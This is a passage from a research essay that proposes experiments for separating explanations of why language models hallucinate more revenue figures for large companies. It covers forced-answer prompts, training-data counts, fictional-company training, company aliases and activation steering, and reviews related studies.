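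The study's main statistic could hide this difference. Suppose two models each fail on 80% of questions about small companies and 40% of questions about large ones, but one guesses often and the other rarely does. The numbers below are invented, and each cell again gives the value for small companies first, then for large ones.

| Model | Wrong, per failure | Wrong, per question | Odds multiplier |
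|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses readily | 40% → 95% | 32% → 38% | 1.30 |
| Guesses rarely | 2% → 10% | 1.6% → 4% | 2.56 |

The cautious model's wrong answers increase by 2.4 percentage points for large companies, compared with 6 for the other model, and remain far rarer. Measured in log-odds, however, the cautious model's increase is much larger. A replication that reported only log-odds slopes could therefore make the safer model look worse.

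## Experiments that would separate the explanations

Repeating the revenue study with newer models would show whether they still give more wrong figures for large companies, but not why, since several explanations predict the same result. To separate these explanations, researchers need to change one possible cause at a time and record what kinds of errors the model makes and how confident it is.

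The table shows what each explanation predicts for large companies compared with small ones. Predictions marked with the same letter are hard to tell apart.

| Explanation | Answer rate | Accuracy when answering | Kind of error | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact frequency | Higher where the text often states the revenue | Higher in the same places | Mostly about rarely stated years | Rises with accuracy |
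| Recognition | Higher for familiar names, whatever the year (A) | Not raised by the name itself | Any plausible figure | May exceed accuracy (A) |
| Association | Higher if related figures prompt an answer | Lower where many figures compete | Real figures for another year, measure or company (B) | High even when wrong |
| Overconfidence | Higher than the model's knowledge justifies (A) | Lower at equal confidence | No particular kind | Exceeds accuracy (A) |
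| Grading | No effect | Looks lower than it is | Real figures under another label, and near misses (B) | High, often with good reason |

Recognition and overconfidence overlap because a familiar name may make the model overconfident. Association and grading also overlap, since both can produce real figures that the grader marks wrong. If a model gives Nvidia's fiscal 2021 revenue when asked about 2021, it may have confused two years, or it may have followed Nvidia's own name for its financial year. Asking about "the financial year that ended on 30 January 2022" would remove the ambiguity. If the model then gives the right figure, the error came from how the year was labelled.

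These causes can also act together, so an experiment that shows one of them matters does not necessarily rule out the others. For example, a model may answer because the company's name is familiar and give a figure from another year because that figure is stated often. A strict error limit may then count the figure as a hallucination even though it is close to the correct one.

### Allowing and requiring an answer

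The simplest experiment asks each question twice, once allowing "I don't know" and once requiring a figure. Shah and colleagues did neither.

In the earlier example, a model answers 20% of questions about small companies and gets a quarter of those answers right. It answers 60% of questions about large companies and gets half of those right. Wrong answers therefore rise with company size, from 15% to 30% of all questions. If the model also had to answer the questions it declined, and got 5% of them right for small companies and 20% for large ones, wrong answers would instead fall with company size, from 91% to 62%.

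A reversal like this would show that the rise in wrong answers depends on the model abstaining less for large companies. If wrong answers still rose when the model had to answer everything, abstention could not be the whole cause, and association or grading would become a more likely explanation.

The declined questions can also show whether the model applies the same standard to all companies. If it declines questions about small companies that it would get right 30% of the time, but answers questions about large companies that it gets right only 15% of the time, something other than its chance of being right must affect the decision. Average accuracy can't show this, because the average for large companies includes many figures the model knows well. A better test is to group questions by a measure such as agreement among repeated samples, and compare how often the model answers for large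 and small companies within each group.

The main difficulty is that requiring a figure may change which figure the model gives as well as whether it answers. A model might give a round number just to comply, or recall a figure it would not have produced under the other prompt. To check, researchers could compare the model's figures on questions it answers under both prompts. If the figures often differ, the two conditions are not measuring the same memory.

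### One company in different years

Comparing Apple with a small pump maker changes the name, the amount of text and the figures all at once. Comparing two years for Apple keeps the name the same. For company $i$ in year $t$, let $f_{it}$ be the number of documents that state its revenue. Researchers could then fit

$$\ln\frac{p_{it}}{1-p_{it}} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta \ln(1+f_{it}),$$

where $p_{it}$ is the probability that the model gives a figure. The company term $\alpha_i$ absorbs anything that stays the same from year to year, including the familiarity of the name. The year term $\delta_t$ absorbs any general reluctance to answer about old dates.

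If the decision to answer depends only on the company's name, $\beta$ should be close to zero. The model would answer as readily about poorly documented years as about well-documented ones, and most of its wrong figures would be for the poorly documented years. A positive $\beta$ would mean that the decision also depends on some memory of the particular figure. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended not to give share prices from before 2014, which suggests that the name isn't the only influence, but they did not count how often the training text stated each price.

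The same comparison can test the association explanation. If a model's wrong figures for poorly documented years often match the company's revenue in well-documented years, the model is probably substituting common figures for rare ones.

The 430 companies with data for all 43 years are a good starting point, but journalists write most about a company's revenue when something unusual happens. Enron's revenue for 2000, about $101 billion, must appear in far more articles than its revenue for 1994, because Enron collapsed in 2001. Its revenue also more than doubled in 2000, so a model that answered with the 1999 figure would be far outside the 10% limit. Researchers should compare years with similar revenue growth. Otherwise, near misses such as the previous year's figure will be more likely to pass in some years than in others.

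### Counting names and revenue statements

When a model's training text is public, researchers can count how often the text mentions each company and how often it states each revenue figure. They can then compare companies that have similar numbers of revenue statements but very different numbers of mentions. If the model gives more wrong figures for the frequently mentioned companies, without giving more right ones, the result would support the recognition explanation. If the number of mentions makes no difference among these companies, fact frequency is the better explanation.

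Such counts are feasible. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) built a searchable index of Dolma, an 11-terabyte text collection used to train the open OLMo models. Searching for 100 names took 20 minutes with the index, compared with 20 hours for an ordinary text search.

Statements of a company's revenue are harder to count than mentions of its name. Christoph and colleagues counted a fact whenever its subject and answer appeared in the same sentence. That rule would miss many company accounts, which may give the name on the first page and the revenue in a table 40 pages later.

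He and colleagues used their counts to test whether the order of two names affects how a model judges the same fact. They asked OLMo 2 32B about real marriages, naming either the frequently mentioned spouse or the rarely mentioned one first. In every row of the table, the more common name appears at least 100,000 times in Dolma.

| Mentions of the rarer spouse | Accepted, common name first | Accepted, rare name first |
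|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 71% | 45% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 77% | 59% |
| 10,000–100,000 | 75% | 66% |

When both names appeared at least 100,000 times, the model accepted about 67% of marriages in either order.

The number of documents that mention both spouses is the same whichever name comes first in the question, so that count can't explain the difference. He and colleagues suggest that writers more often make the famous person the subject of the sentence, which would give the model more training examples in that order. But they tested only true statements, and counted a fact as recognised if the model accepted it in any of up to 36 combinations of alternative names. A model that is more likely to answer "yes" when a question starts with a familiar name would produce the same result. Including false marriages in the test would separate this tendency from knowledge of who married whom.

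For revenue, the biggest problem with counting is that companies mentioned often usually have their revenue stated often too. Few famous companies will have a rarely stated revenue figure for a recent year, so the estimates may depend heavily on a few unusual cases. Researchers also need an open model that abstains often enough for abstention to vary.

### Training on invented companies

Training a model on text about invented companies avoids this problem, because researchers can choose how often each name and figure appears. Suppose they invent four groups of companies, one for each combination of a rare or common name with a rare or common revenue figure. A rare name appears in 60 sentences and a common one in 5,000. A rare revenue figure appears in 2 of its company's sentences and a common one in 50. The other sentences describe things such as products and offices, and contain no financial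 figures.

The table assumes that the model recalls 5% of rare figures and 60% of common ones. If it can't recall a figure, it guesses 10% of the time. In the last column, a common name raises the guessing rate to 60%. The table also assumes that every guess is wrong.

| Name | Revenue figure | Correct | Wrong, if the name has no effect | Wrong, if recognition encourages guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
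| Rare | Rare | 5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Common | Rare | 5% | 9.5% | 57% |
| Rare | Common | 60% | 4% | 4% |
| Common | Common | 60% | 4% | 24% |

Real small companies mostly resemble the first row, and real large companies the last. Between these rows, correct answers rise from 5% to 60%. Wrong answers rise from 9.5% to 24% if recognition encourages guessing, and fall to 4% if it doesn't. The clearest test compares the first two rows, which differ only in the number of mentions.

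If association causes the errors, the extra sentences should have no effect, because they contain no financial figures. In another version, researchers could use sentences that give the company's profit, market value and revenue for other years. If wrong answers increase only in this version, and often match those figures, association is the better explanation. To test for overconfidence, researchers could compare the model's accuracy on common and rare names when its confidence is the same.

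The model would also need training in when to abstain, and this training could determine the result. If every refusal example concerns a company the model has never seen, the model may just learn to refuse when a name is unfamiliar. The refusal examples should therefore include companies whose names are common in the text but whose revenue is missing from it.

Several existing datasets could help. The prompts in *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025) generate profiles of fictional companies with revenue and market capitalisation. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) uses invented people with four attributes, such as a university and a year of birth, so that researchers can be sure which facts are new to the model. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) trained models on web-style documents about invented events and reported that realistic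 fictional text is hard to produce.

### What training experiments have found

Earlier experiments have used parts of this design, but none of those described here varied mentions and facts independently in a model that could abstain. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* varied how often invented biographies appeared in training. But repeating a whole biography makes both the person's name and the facts about them more common, as happens with real companies.

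Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on biographies of invented people. The models first learned which answers were common, such as which universities appeared most often. After a long period with little progress, they began to learn facts about individuals. At the same point, they began making confident wrong predictions about people who weren't in the training data, though they were less confident than about people they had seen.

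A model can therefore give confident wrong answers about a name it has never seen. This supports the idea that familiarity with a name matters mainly after a model has learned to refuse questions about unfamiliar names. Zucchet and colleagues also found that further training on new people quickly damaged what the models had learned about the original ones, and that mixing in some of the original biographies only partly prevented this. Training an existing chat model on invented companies could therefore change its behavior in unintended ways, but training a model from scratch is usually affordable only at a small size.

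*It's All Training* (2026) comes closest to testing mentions without facts. The researchers trained a model on text generated from about 52,000 Wikipedia articles, then asked it to describe 500 subjects of those articles and 600 other subjects. Of those 600, 298 were named somewhere in the training text and 302 never were.

The model declined to describe 20% of the subjects of the training articles, 59% of the subjects mentioned only in passing and 74% of the subjects never mentioned. When it did describe never-mentioned subjects, 55% of the claims that the researchers could check against Wikipedia were right. The figure was 62% for all 600 other subjects together, so it must have been higher for those mentioned in passing.

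If replies about both groups contained the same number of checkable claims, the model made about 2.1 right and 1.1 wrong claims per subject mentioned in passing, compared with 1.1 right and 0.9 wrong per subject never mentioned. This would be a small version of the pattern in the revenue study.

However, it is not clean evidence for recognition. The researchers describe the mentions as carrying no facts, but half of the mentioned subjects appeared at least 114 times, and some of that text may have revealed facts about them. Other matches were accidental, such as those for the title "The 1", which appeared more than 87,000 times. A separate model trained on web text also declined to answer less often about the mentioned subjects (2%, against 12% for the others), so the two groups probably differed in other ways.

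Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, tested association more directly. They invented 50 pairs of people who shared four facts and differed in a fifth, then continued training three models on text about these people. They varied how much more often a shared fact appeared with one person than with the other, and measured how far mentioning that fact shifted each model's preference between the two.

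| Model | No difference in frequency | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.028 | 0.232 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.002 | 0.064 |
| Ministral-3 | 0.013 | 0.564 |

The values measure the shift in log-probability. All three models increasingly favored the person they had seen more often with the fact, although the fact was equally true of both people. This is good evidence that repeated associations can influence an answer. But the models had to choose between two names, so the result can't show whether associations also make a model less likely to abstain.

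Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained models with 163 million parameters, varied how often names appeared in the training text, and asked questions such as which of two countries is larger. Early in training, the models tended to choose the country mentioned more often in that text. Later, they favored a position in the question, such as the first country named. With enough examples of the task, they learned to compare the areas.

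In ordinary text, a few countries appear very often and most appear rarely. When Chan and colleagues selected text that mentioned all the countries about equally often, the early preference for common names became much weaker, and the models learned the correct comparison sooner. Selecting different text also changes its topics, as the researchers acknowledge, so name frequency may not explain the whole difference.

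A similar sequence appeared in OLMo 2 32B, a much larger model trained on ordinary text. At the earliest saved stage of training, name frequency was the best predictor of the model's choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine versions that asked for the smaller value, where the more common name is usually wrong. By the end of training, other influences had mostly replaced the preference for common names.

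These experiments show that frequent names can cause wrong answers, at least early in training. But the wrong answers in the revenue study are numbers, so the model cannot have produced them by choosing a frequent name, as it did in these experiments.

### One company under several names

Researchers could ask a model for a company's revenue in a past year under two different names, since the correct answer is the same for both. For example, they could ask for the 1999 revenue of Yum! Brands and of Tricon Global Restaurants, which was the company's name until 2002. They could do the same with common and legal names, such as John Deere and Deere & Company.

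If recognition matters, the model should abstain more often when given an obscure name, including on questions it would otherwise get wrong. If it answers just as often but gets more answers wrong, the obscure name is probably making recall harder instead.

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked models for the same facts using different names for the same subject, taken from the alternative titles that redirect to a Wikipedia article. Pythia-12B, an open model, gave David Guetta's occupation as "DJ" when the question used his usual name, but as "actor" when it used his pseudonym, Jack Back.

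In a preliminary test of Pythia with 14,489 pairs of questions, changing the name affected whether the answer was right in 23.7% of cases. The published counts imply that accuracy was 49% with the usual name and 34% with the alternative. With the alternative name, Pythia missed 40% of the questions it answered correctly with the usual name, and correctly answered 8% of those it missed with the usual name. In a larger test of 13 models, differences in spelling and punctuation mattered much less than abbreviations and entirely different names.

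The group also counted how often the training text mentioned each subject under any name, and how often it used the name in the question. The table gives the correlation between each count and accuracy after accounting for the other count. Each cell gives the result for usual names first, then for alternative names.

| Model | Mentions under any name | Uses of the name in the question |
|---|---|---|
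| Pythia-12B | 0.148, 0.146 | −0.009, 0.064 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.127, 0.120 | −0.010, 0.106 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.113, 0.065 | −0.032, 0.114 |

A subject's total mentions help predict accuracy even when the question uses an unusual name, so models seem to transfer some knowledge between names. But all the correlations are weak, and the counts measure how often the subject is mentioned, not how often the fact is stated. The prompts also included 15 examples of answered questions, which probably discouraged abstention. The results therefore show that names affect recall, but not whether they affect the decision to answer.

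Changing a company's name affects recall and recognition at once, so this design is less precise than training on invented companies. A model may also fail to connect the two names. When Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B whether two names referred to the same subject, its accuracy was 52% with matching and non-matching pairs weighted equally, barely better than guessing. For companies, researchers should also exclude names that have passed from one business to another, such as AT&T.

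### Companies that suddenly became famous

In January 2021, small investors drove the share price of the video-game retailer GameStop from under $20 to a peak of more than $480. News coverage of the company increased greatly, but probably little of it was about revenue from ten years earlier. If recognizing a company makes a model more likely to answer questions about it, models trained after the surge should answer more questions about GameStop's old revenue than earlier models did, without getting many more right. If only the frequency of the revenue figures in the training data matters, there should be little change.

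Researchers could compare a model trained on text from before the surge with one trained on later text. Newer models differ in many other ways, so they would also need similar retailers that did not become famous. If $w$ is the share of wrong answers about years before 2021, the effect of the added fame is roughly

$$(w_{\text{GameStop, later}} - w_{\text{GameStop, earlier}}) - (w_{\text{others, later}} - w_{\text{others, earlier}}).$$

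For example, if wrong answers rise from 20% to 50% for GameStop and from 20% to 30% for the other retailers, GameStop's extra rise is 20 percentage points. To show that recognition caused this extra rise, researchers would also have to check that abstentions fell and correct answers barely changed.

However, GameStop is a single company, and it was already well known before its surge in 2021. Many models from before the surge also had little or no training in when to abstain. The Robinhood data that Shah and colleagues used could help find more examples, but they end in 2020.

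The revenue study's data allow a much larger test. Researchers could take companies that were about the same size in 1997 and compare those that later became very large with those that stayed small. A current model answering a question about Apple in 1997 has also been trained on text about Apple's later success. If the model gives more wrong answers about 1997 for the companies that later became very large, recognition becomes a more plausible explanation. Articles about successful companies often discuss their early years, though, so researchers would still need to account for how often the training text states the 1997 figures.

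### Changing the familiarity signal

The most direct test of recognition would change a model's internal representation of how familiar a company is without changing the question. Steering has already turned refusals about people on and off in some models, but not in others. Researchers could calculate a familiarity direction for companies, as Brzezinka did for athletes, and add or subtract it while the model processes the names of other companies.

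If recognition encourages guessing, making an obscure company seem familiar should make the model answer more often but no more accurately, and most of the extra answers would be wrong. Making Apple seem unfamiliar should make the model abstain more often, even for years whose revenue it can recall. If greater familiarity also makes the model more accurate about obscure companies, familiarity probably helps it retrieve figures too.

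Pushing the recognition signal far beyond its normal range may produce refusals that would never occur in ordinary use. A better test would lower the signal for large companies to the level typical of small ones. If this removed half of the difference in answer rates between the two groups, recognition would account for about half of that difference in the model tested.

The signal might also reflect something other than familiarity, such as the length of a name or the industry it suggests. In the study of Polish models, Brzezinka found that the number of tokens in a name alone partly separated famous athletes from invented ones, with an AUROC of 0.61 or 0.68, depending on how the model split names into tokens. Researchers should therefore match companies by name length and industry. They should also check that random changes of the same strength don't have a similar effect.

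This test requires access to a model's internal activity. Outside researchers could run it on Llama-3-8B, whose wrong answers rose steeply with company size, but they could not run it on GPT-4o.
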